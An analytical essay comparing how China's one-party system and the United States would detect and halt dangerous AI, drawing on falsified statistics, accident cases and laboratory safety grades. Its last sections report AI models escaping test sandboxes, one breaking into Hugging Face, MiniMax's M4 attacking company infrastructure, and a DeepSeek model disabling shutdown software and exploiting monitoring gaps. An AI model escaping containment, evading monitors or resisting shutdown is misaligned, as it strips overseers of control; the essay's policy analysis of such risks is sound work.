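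### The crackdown and the retreat

The party's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 leaves little doubt that it can stop a company once it decides to. Officials suspended the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They began a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. They also wiped out much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

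But the regime first has to know there is something to stop. A share listing has a public date, and a tutoring company has customers and classrooms, but an AI model is trained inside a data centre, and officials may depend on the company to tell them what the model can do. The crackdown was also about monopolies, inequality and the party's authority, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would act on a technical warning they only half understood.

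The retreat began in late 2022, when ChatGPT showed the leaders that Chinese AI was behind. The economy was also in trouble, with growth falling to 3.1 per cent that year and youth unemployment reaching 21.3 per cent the following June. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, joined the internet regulator in signing the softened chatbot rules, and the government put off a general AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

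Zero-COVID lockdowns, a property crisis and new American restrictions on chips contributed to the slump along with the crackdown. Still, the leaders evidently decided that they had to be less hard on technology companies.

Singer and Sheehan's account of China's policy cycles suggests that Beijing loosens control whenever it feels technologically behind. If this pattern continues, Beijing will be least willing to halt an AI project when it thinks it is losing to the Americans, which is also when a company would be most tempted to skip precautions. The regime's concern for its own survival would then fail to restrain AI development when restraint was most needed.

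After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the state tightened its control over the company. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they met its managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. These measures show that the party can intervene in a leading laboratory, but they were meant to stop people and secrets from leaving and did nothing to make the models safer.

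### What else the party wants from AI

A party that wants control will also want AI as a tool for it. By the early 2020s the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Hikvision led in computer vision for surveillance. None of this requires AGI, and a facial recognition system isn't going to escape human control. The demand for surveillance therefore explains why the party wants AI, but not why it would risk building dangerous AI.

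An autocrat might also want more capable AI because he depends on police, soldiers and colleagues who can turn on him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. Shih notes that Xi has lately been purging generals he promoted himself. A leader who can't trust his generals may like the idea of machines that always obey. That would give him a reason to hurry, but also a strong reason to solve the problem of control, because he would have to trust the machines instead.

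Military competition is a more direct source of danger. Shih says that beating the United States is a very important objective for Xi personally. Years before the current race, Addison argued in *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* that if China kept a superintelligence confined and a rival didn't, China would cede the race. The implication that every precaution sacrifices some power is only partly right, because an army has little use for a weapon that disobeys. Safety and military advantage conflict when there isn't time to test a system properly, and a leader who believes a rival is about to pull ahead may well decide there isn't enough time.

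The party also wants independence from foreign technology. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in 2025 that chip exports would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark reminded many Chinese people of the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*. The third round of China's main state chip fund was worth $47 billion. The desire for independence has probably slowed Chinese AI so far, because officials have pushed companies towards weaker domestic chips. If those chips caught up, the same policy would let Chinese companies build faster, and Washington would lose its main means of restraining them.

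The government of the United Arab Emirates would hardly need a crackdown to stop G42, because its national security adviser already chairs the company. But that also gives the official best placed to halt a dangerous project a stake in the company's success. The country also relies on foreign partners, so its rulers might not understand the models running in a data centre even though they could switch it off. Shih expects China to be a major customer for the cloud computing capacity being built in the Gulf. An Emirati ruler could therefore want control as much as Xi does and still have less of it.

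### Would China do less alignment work if it led?

Some people who want America to stay ahead argue that Chinese developers would put less effort into alignment. Most research on how AI might escape human control and how to prevent it has come from Western countries, and fewer people in China specialise in it. A Chinese lead would probably also be narrow, since the Americans are ahead now, and a country with a narrow lead has little time to spare for safety. Chinese companies would also meet the hard problems first, so they could not continue as the fast followers that Martin Chorzempa describes.

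One reply is that the research gap partly reflects who has had the best models. Chinese researchers with more advanced systems would have more to study and more reason to worry. A Chinese lead might also mean the state had put the country's laboratories under one command, so they no longer had to race each other.

There are some signs of greater effort on safety. Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those that companies worldwide had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A few weeks later, China launched its own counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan think it has strong government support. Neither fact shows how much alignment work the companies do. Singer and Sheehan also warn that closer attention from the party may make companies more hesitant to depart from its unspoken norms. State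 control could therefore reduce racing between laboratories but also discourage them from being more careful than officials ask.

Other sceptics question whether an American lead would be better at all. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, asks whether anyone has justified that assumption. The post is about whose interests an obedient AI would serve, which is a separate question from whether the AI would obey. Someone could dread a future run by the Chinese Communist Party and still think the party would be quicker than Washington to shut down an AI that threatened it.

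## Does one-party technocratic planning catch errors or hide them?

A government willing to shut down a dangerous AI project still has to find out that the project is dangerous. In China, that usually means an engineer, a manager or a local official has to report bad news to someone who can end their career. Admirers of Chinese planning think the system is good at finding mistakes early, while critics think officials hide them until they are too big to conceal.

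### The case for the planners

Elected leaders have a reason to avoid policies that cost money now and bring benefits after the next election, while leaders who don't face voters can, in principle, wait. Economists call this argument the Lee thesis, after Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for three decades. China is now its most popular example. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* credits the Chinese state with a reasonably competent bureaucracy that put long-term capital into strategic industries. Patience would help with AI too, because a careful developer gives up sales this year to avoid a disaster that may be many years away.

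The second part of the case is that technically trained officials understand what they are regulating. This described China better twenty years ago. In 2002, all nine people chosen for the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, had trained as engineers or geologists. Of the seven chosen in 2022, only three have technical degrees: Xi Jinping in chemical engineering, Li Qiang in agricultural machinery and Ding Xuexiang in mechanical engineering. Only Ding has had a long technical career, with 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai, partly as a manager.

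Technical careers are more common in the full Politburo. By a rough count, seven of the 24 people appointed in 2022 had worked in fields such as rocketry, weapons, nuclear safety and medicine, but none had worked in computing. Someone who has launched rockets probably knows more about testing than someone who has spent a career in propaganda. But that knowledge helps little if the Politburo receives false test results.

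China also tries out policies locally first. A city tests an idea, other cities copy it, and the central government adopts it if it seems to work. China's policy of recruiting talented people from abroad began this way in cities such as Wuxi. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020) quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who points out that local trials reduce the risk to central leaders and provide "welcome scapegoats" when something fails.

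Policy trials catch errors only if bad policies can visibly fail in them. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 Chinese policy experiments since 1980 and found that over 80 per cent took place in areas that were richer than average. Local politicians seeking promotion also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and other places couldn't match those resources when the policy became national. Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully correct for either problem.

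A city can safely try out delivery robots or an AI system for hospital bookings. If the robots block the pavements, the mayor can withdraw them. Local trials offer much less protection against an AI that might copy itself to other computers, because the failure wouldn't stay in the city that ran the trial.

The party also gets information from people outside the government. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes a "bounded" pluralism, in which the party tolerates private companies, commercial media and respected universities but supervises them. These groups have helped the party identify social problems and negotiate reforms. For example, the protections for delivery drivers in China's rule on recommendation algorithms began with a magazine article.

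### Provinces that got there first

Zeng argues that China's AI policy developed mostly from the provinces up, whereas people who admire or fear Chinese planning tend to picture Beijing giving orders and the provinces carrying them out. In 2015 and 2016, before the State Council published its national AI plan, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after 2017, but many of these continued old plans under a new label so that the provinces could claim central government money for things they were already doing.

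On this account, local officials and companies drive much of China's AI effort because they want growth and funding. They know little about geopolitics and compete with each other for workers and capital. Beijing keeps its slogans vague so that every province can find something in them that suits it.

Some of Zeng's counting is generous. The early plans Zeng cites include Guangdong's programme for "intelligent manufacturing", which many people would call factory automation. Several central agencies also issued a joint AI plan in May 2016, so some of that year's provincial plans may have followed Beijing's lead. Zeng was also writing before ChatGPT, and the largest models now come from a few companies whose ambitions have little to do with provincial plans. But the main point holds for the hundreds of smaller projects that make up most of the effort.

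This competition limits some errors and hides others. If 14 provinces try different approaches, one bad idea won't ruin the whole country. But provincial officials who want next year's subsidy have every reason to describe their AI programmes as safe and successful, and those who have cut corners will make the same claim. Officials in Beijing then have to compare reports that were all written to impress them.

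### Bad news on its way up

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They say censorship produces "disaster amnesia", because people who never hear about an accident can't demand that anyone prevent the next one. They also think a country trying to overtake a leader accepts more risk than the leader does. And they expect Chinese officials to make accidents worse by hiding the early signs from their superiors.

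Their best evidence concerns this last claim. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years. Many of those officials were promoted even after their superiors knew. In 2002 the government covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months.

COVID-19 is more worrying for AI because Beijing had prepared for this problem by building an internet-based disease reporting system after SARS. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) recounts that officials in Wuhan did not use the system when a new disease appeared at the end of 2019. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept denying new cases until important local political meetings were over. A rule requiring Chinese laboratories to report AI incidents could fail in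 the same way, because the people who knew about an incident would have the most to lose by reporting it.

Drexel and Kelley's claim about amnesia is weaker. They cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. They attribute the gap to censorship, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that technology and rising incomes arrived together in China. And public optimism doesn't make engineers careless. Drexel and Kelley also say that much of Beijing's AI legislation aims only to keep companies obedient and competitive, but they overlook the rules that protect delivery drivers.

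A party resolution on history that Xi directed accused officials under earlier leaders of "feigned compliance", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority*. His solution was to strengthen the party's control and his own. The commission, which advises the US Congress, concluded in 2022 that this improved coordination but limited the leaders' ability to correct mistakes. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, but its conclusion seems plausible, because an official who fears Xi more than he feared Xi's predecessors is less likely to ignore an order but also less likely to call it a mistake.

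### Targets met on paper

Good evidence that officials falsify reports is hard to get, because successful lies go undetected. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a way to get it in a 2017 study of China's "death ceilings". From 2004, Beijing set each province a maximum number of accidental deaths in categories such as road traffic and industrial accidents. Officials whose provinces exceeded a ceiling were less likely to be promoted.

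Fisman and Wang divided the deaths each province reported by its ceiling. Nobody can control accidents precisely, so honest reports should fall just above the ceiling about as often as just below it. If the ceiling were 1,000 road deaths, for example, totals of 995 and 1,005 should be about equally common. If 40 reports fell just below the ceiling and only 4 just above it, some officials would probably have left deaths out. Fisman and Wang found such a sharp drop at the ceiling in every category of death.

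They also found that deaths fell more in provinces that had given city officials similar incentives. This could mean that the programme saved lives, that more officials were falsifying reports, or both. The study shows convincingly that officials manipulated figures near the ceiling, but it can't show how much of the overall decline was real.

Governments also exaggerate economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official figures from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is very hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

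Martinez found that the gap remained when he accounted for economic structure, level of development and many other differences that might make autocracies produce less light for each dollar of output. The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. But 35 per cent is an average for autocracies as a group, and it would be wrong to treat it as a measurement of China alone.

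A safety target for AI could easily encourage misreporting, as the death ceiling did. If Beijing judged provinces by their number of AI incidents, local officials would have a reason to classify a serious incident as a routine software fault. An AI incident would also be easier to hide than a road death, which leaves a body and a family.

China's top leaders do sometimes learn of planning errors eventually. Xi described his campaign against rural poverty as a great success that owed much to big data and AI. He later acknowledged flaws in it, including cases where officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and some of those villagers became poor again. He also questioned whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach, but by then they had already caused harm.

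### When the machine agrees with the leader

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace think AI could make these problems worse. They compare governments to machine-learning systems, since both act, observe the results and adjust. Democratic leaders can learn from elections, a free press and an opposition when they are wrong, though not always clearly. Autocrats have suppressed most of these sources of criticism, so they find AI that can use data to work out what citizens think very attractive.

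But someone has to choose the data and tell the system what to look for. Suppose the police train a program on arrest records to find dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, the program will flag more of that group, the police will arrest more of them, and the new arrests will seem to prove the program right. This happens in democracies too, but there the people affected can protest and sometimes win. Farrell and colleagues argue that in an autocracy, officials share the program's biases and nobody is in a position to point them out.

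AI censorship could also deprive leaders of information they now get from complaints. The essay mentions research from 2013 suggesting that Chinese censors had been slow to remove some online complaints because the leadership learned something useful from them. A system that deleted every complaint within seconds would make the country look calmer than it was.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* raises another problem that more data won't solve. Any program that looks for threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the state punishes loyal people and makes enemies, and if it is high, the state misses real threats. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of a billion are plotting against the government. A program that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90,000 plotters and about 10 million innocent people.

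But AI can also help a central government catch officials lying. Beijing could check its provinces' figures with Martinez's method, which needs only satellite images and published statistics. Newer language models can read millions of petitions and local reports, which no ministry has the staff to do. Such models were much weaker when Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2022. Whether AI gives a leader accurate information or just what he wants to hear probably depends on whether people are allowed to build systems that can contradict him.

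This can also distort how a government judges its rivals. If Xi's staff used an AI system to summarise American policy, and adjusted it whenever its conclusions annoyed him, he could become very confident in a badly mistaken view of what Washington intended. American officials could make the same mistake about China, although they would find it harder to stop newspapers from pointing it out.

### Very good years and very bad ones

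If autocracies are bad at correcting errors, their results should vary more than those of democracies, because good and terrible plans alike will go ahead without obstruction. Economists have repeatedly found this pattern in growth rates. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports a 2002 study by Almeida and Ferreira, which found that the variance of growth, a measure of how widely the rates spread, was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships than in democracies.

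That makes the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, about 2.1 times larger. Suppose growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2 per cent in both groups and a standard deviation of 2 points for democracies and 4.2 for dictatorships. A dictatorship would have about an 8 per cent chance of shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a democracy. It would also have about an 8 per cent chance of growing by more than 8 per cent.

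False statistics probably don't explain a gap of that size. If every dictatorship inflated its growth by the 35 per cent that Martinez estimated, that would multiply the variance by about 1.8, not 4.5.

Many of the countries that grew fastest were autocracies, but so were many of those that collapsed, which people who study only the successes can easily miss. NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* says that "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa", the dictator who had himself crowned emperor of the Central African Republic.

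The Lee thesis would still have some support if a fair number of autocrats planned for their people's long-term welfare. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tested this using data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. It combined measures of health, education, other public goods and commitment to good decision-making into one score for what it calls long-term benevolence. After allowing for many other differences between countries, it found that democracies scored higher than autocracies in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation.

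Millemaci and colleagues then looked for unusually benevolent autocracies. If enlightened rulers explained the growth miracles, some autocracies should have had exceptionally high scores. But democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to exceed every threshold they tried. They conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably owed their growth to their regimes' self-interest. Singapore does score well, so the finding describes what is typical. Well-run countries may also be more likely to become democracies. The researchers tried to rule this out with statistical methods, which they admit have limits.

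None of these studies measured the safety of a technology, but a wide spread of results matters more for AI than for economic growth. A country can recover from a decade of terrible growth, but later successes in AI development would not make up for permanently losing control of an AI system.

### What changes when one man decides

"Autocracy" covers very different governments. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from autocracies with stronger institutions, such as Singapore. Between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Growing one percentage point faster for fifty years leaves a country's income about 64 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

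Those averages could reflect other differences between the countries, so the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

log income = *a* × autocracy + *p* × personalist autocracy + past income + country effect + year effect

The number *a* is the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and *p* is the extra effect of personalist rule. The country and year effects remove fixed differences between countries and shocks that hit all countries at once. The model controls for past income because governments often fall during recessions, and the new regime could otherwise look responsible for the slump. Across eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personalism, personalist regimes accounted for the gap whenever autocracies did worse than democracies.

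These comparisons between countries show cause and effect only if nothing else was changing both the regime and the economy. Institutionalised autocracies also had a much wider spread of growth rates than democracies, despite a similar average. *Democracy versus dictatorship* (Sen, Pritchett and colleagues, 2016) found that party-based autocracies did better than democracies when growth was speeding up but did not limit the damage when it slowed down, which suggests that ruling parties are better at pursuing a course of action than at stopping it.

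*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) found a similar divide in decisions about war. Weeks sorted autocracies by whether civilians or soldiers dominated the government and by whether colleagues could punish the leader, then compared how often each type started military conflicts. The four types were civilian "machines" and military "juntas", where colleagues could punish the leader, and civilian "bosses" and military "strongmen", where they couldn't.

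Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Civilian officials in a machine are sceptical of war, and a leader who starts a foolish one may lose his job. Military officers are readier to use force, so juntas are more dangerous. Bosses and strongmen have nobody to restrain them, and Weeks argues that people who reach these positions also tend to be unusually willing to use violence.

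China under Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, was close to collective rule by senior party leaders. In 2007 the party formally described collective leadership as a way to prevent arbitrary decisions by one person, because it remembered what had happened under Mao. Under Xi, party media now praise "decision by one authority", a phrase once used as a criticism. Blattman and colleagues name Xi and Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed checks on their power.

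If Weeks's result holds, China is more likely to start a conflict now than it was under Hu, even though it had no elections then either. But only one of her two mechanisms clearly applies. Xi now has fewer colleagues who could punish him, but he rose through a party that chose its leaders collectively, not through the kind of violent struggle that brings leaders like Saddam Hussein to power. China has also not fought a major war since 1979.

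Applying the result to AI requires assuming that a leader's colleagues would recognize the danger. Starting a war and approving a risky AI project are both gambles in which other people bear most of the risk, and in both cases a leader may need colleagues who dare to object. But generals have long understood the dangers of war. A Politburo with plenty of power over Xi would still not restrain him if its members thought the AI project was safe.

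### Six cases of dangerous technology

The statistics give little evidence of how warnings travel. Accidents give more, because investigators often work out afterwards who knew about the danger. The table covers three Chinese cases, one Soviet and two American. It includes China's pause in approving nuclear plants because the Chinese government was responding to another country's accident, the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

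| Case | Who knew of the danger? | Who could speak? | How fast did correction come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reactor designers, who had seen the control-rod flaw at another plant in 1983 | Specialists, in secret | The nearest city emptied after about 36 hours, and changes to similar reactors took years |
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers at the booster's maker, and some NASA managers | Engineers, but only inside the programme until the accident | A public commission reported in just over four months, and shuttles flew again after 32 |
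| China's nuclear pause, 2011 | A government research office, which had warned in January about the pace of building | Official advisers, and a few scientists in public | Approvals stopped five days after the earthquake |
| Wenzhou rail crash, 2011 | Railway officials had accepted badly designed signalling equipment | Passengers and journalists, for about a week | Speed cuts and a freeze on new projects came within weeks, and a report after five months |
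| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | The scientist's team, and several American scientists | Nearly everyone who knew, but few did | The government stopped the work within days of the news and made it a crime in 2021 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Some Boeing staff, and the American regulator after the first crash | Boeing staff, internally | China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and America two days later |

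Drexel and Kelley open their essay with Chernobyl, which supports their argument. The reactor's operators didn't know that pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly increase its power. Soviet leaders didn't publicly announce the accident until two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation.

The Challenger disaster, three months earlier, shows that a free country can also ignore a warning. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Openness helped much more afterwards, when the engineers testified to a presidential commission and the whole country learned about the seals. Even then the lesson didn't last, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after managers had again grown used to a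 known defect.

The 737 MAX is even harder to reconcile with the idea that democracies correct errors quickly. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed. After the first crash killed 189 people, the American regulator estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator let the planes keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people.

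China's regulator was the first to ground the MAX. It deserves some credit, but the decision was easy because the manufacturer was American and China was building a rival plane. The nuclear pause is much better evidence of Chinese caution. China had more than two dozen reactors under construction, and its state companies stood to lose from a delay. The State Council still ordered inspections of every plant and didn't resume approvals until October 2012, when it demanded more advanced safety designs and kept new plants on the coast. The pause would not count as reckless under any of the three tests, because the government recognised the danger, took costly precautions and stopped when it received a warning.

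No Chinese official had to admit a mistake to cause that pause, though, because the televised warning concerned a Japanese company. The first reaction to China's own failure at Wenzhou was very different. After two high-speed trains collided there and killed 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage, and passengers and journalists spread the news online before censors stopped them.

The reforms after Wenzhou suggest that Beijing can correct an error very effectively once it can't deny it. The government cut train speeds, disciplined 54 people and later abolished the railway ministry. Over the next ten years the high-speed network grew several times over without another disaster on that scale. Drexel and Kelley say that the reforms had little effect on safety, but that is probably unfair.

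The gene-editing case is more mixed. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, secretly edited embryos that became the world's first gene-edited babies. State media briefly praised him, then the government turned on him amid international outrage, and a court sent him to prison. More than a hundred Chinese scientists had publicly condemned the work as soon as they heard of it. But some American scientists had known beforehand and told no authority, although they lived in a country with a free press. Chinese guidelines already forbade the work but carried no serious penalty. China's current guidance on losing control of AI also carries no serious penalty.

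### Why more cases won't settle it

A writer could make either system look worse by choosing six other cases. Millemaci and colleagues make this point about economic growth, where many autocracies have failed and a few have done very well, so writers can find examples for any argument. Lists of accidents have another problem, because they can include only accidents that became public. If China hides more of its accidents than America does, a list of known accidents will make China look safer than it is. Foreign writers who look for Chinese disasters bias the list in the other direction.

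Prevented disasters are missing too. If a Chinese inspector quietly closed a dangerous chemical plant last year, neither Foreign Affairs nor the People's Daily is likely to have written about it. A fair comparison would need every accident and near miss in the same industry, and some measure of how much each country used the technology.

Civil aviation comes closest to having a record outsiders can check, because a crashed airliner is very hard to hide and airlines publish how much they fly. After reforming its aviation rules, China had no major airline crash between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern plane crashed, killing 132 people. In 2025 the regulator declined to release its findings on that crash, citing national security. Chinese aviation has therefore been safe for a long time, even though officials are willing to withhold the cause of an accident from the public.

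### From reactors to AI

In several of these cases, news came from outside the chain of command. Swedish monitors detected the fallout from Chernobyl, Japanese reactors failed on live television, passengers at Wenzhou could report the crash from their phones, and foreign journalists broke the story of the gene-edited babies. In Wuhan, local officials and the doctors they could punish held the first evidence, and Beijing lost weeks. The Chinese system is probably weakest at catching errors that nobody outside it has noticed yet.

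An early AI failure could be easy to hide because it might have no outside witnesses. A model that deceived its testers would leave no wreckage or radiation for outsiders to detect. The few engineers who noticed might work for a company about to raise money, in a province that had promised Beijing a success. American laboratories are also tempted to keep failures quiet, but their employees can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress with much less fear of prison.

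Time also matters more with AI. China could spend 19 months reviewing its nuclear plans because reactors don't improve during a review. After Wenzhou and Fukushima, Beijing showed that it could act quickly and halt a whole industry. Those strengths are useful against AI only if the first serious accident is small enough to survive.

On the other hand, AI companies are less isolated than Soviet reactor designers were. Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights let foreigners look for faults that no Chinese official has reported, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. A government that wanted to learn about problems early would have good reason to protect that practice. But outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for its own research, and China's approval process for public chatbots doesn't cover it either.

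## How do China and the United States compare, and is the race itself the cause?

The worst publicly known AI accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. Those companies also published more safety tests than their Chinese rivals, and one of them twice paused some of its training. Counting accidents isn't a fair way to compare the two countries, partly because the American companies have the strongest models.

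### Permission to release

A Chinese company must test a public chatbot's answers and register the chatbot before release. No American federal law imposes a similar duty. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for a few days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

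The withdrawal shows that Washington can stop a leading model within days. It is weaker evidence that Washington fears losing control of AI, because a government that only wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners would have done the same. Baidu's wait for permission to release ERNIE is similarly ambiguous evidence of Beijing's motives.

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI safety laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

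### Grading the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available scoring of both countries' AI companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. Two of the areas are risk assessment, which covers how companies test for dangerous abilities, and current harms, which covers how their models score on outside safety benchmarks and what damage the models have done.

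| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
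| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but regime type alone can't explain the ranking. xAI scored lower than two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral came last, although France is a democracy and the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

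The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Some of the gap between the countries is therefore probably a gap in openness. The Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, where reviewers depend on what a company chooses to publish. On current harms, where outsiders can run many of the tests themselves, Z.ai and Alibaba scored just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and above Meta. (American companies also lost marks over lawsuits about users' deaths, which may be harder to bring or to report in China.)

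A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis has the same weakness. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result, and only nine had one by the day of release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies may have tested more models privately. The total also averages about 95 models per company, so many of them must be minor versions. Without a matching count for American companies, the figure shows how secretive Chinese companies are about safety testing but is weak evidence that they are careless.

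Some Chinese testing is public. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. But it anonymised most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers can't tell which models to avoid. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group was much more direct, reporting that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

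Chinese safety research also resembles Western research more than the grades might suggest. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to Import AI, an American newsletter, the assessment's concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories.

The American leaders have serious gaps too. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help a person cause real harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after the model had been in broad use inside the company, a period when it could escape. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".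 The institute campaigns on extreme risks and several of its reviewers have long warned about them, so other experts might have marked less harshly. But the institute's reviewers had no obvious reason to be harsher on American companies than on Chinese ones.

The index is already out of date on one point. It says that DeepSeek has no safety framework, but DeepSeek published a summary of one on 3 December 2026. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers:

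1. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can go out with its weights once it passes the usual safety tests.
2. A model that matches the best open-weight model, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
3. A model that matches the best closed models can go out with its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

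DeepSeek will sensibly test the models without the filters that protect its own website, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. But the tiers are weak because they depend on what competitors have released. If another company gives away a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, DeepSeek can put a slightly weaker one in the lowest tier. That one release would add little danger, as DeepSeek could argue, but if a dozen companies reason this way, they could keep raising the level of danger that each considers normal.

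### Accidents and pauses

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from tests. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got around a British government test environment, but that Frontier Security, the American firm that discovered this, did not see it try to breach other companies' websites.

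OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 刘 writes that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards.

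Chinese laboratories have announced no comparable pause. They may not have had an accident that called for one, or they may have had one and not disclosed it. But MiniMax disclosed in December that its new model, M4, had escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure during tests. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, the company said it had strengthened its defences and held back some of the model's abilities from the public version. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which presents this as proof of Chinese responsibility, but the admission is believable because it reflects badly on the company.

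| Measure | China | United States | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty before release | Registration and tests of a chatbot's answers | No federal licence in law, but the government has forced a withdrawal. Some states require safety plans | How officials in either country decide |
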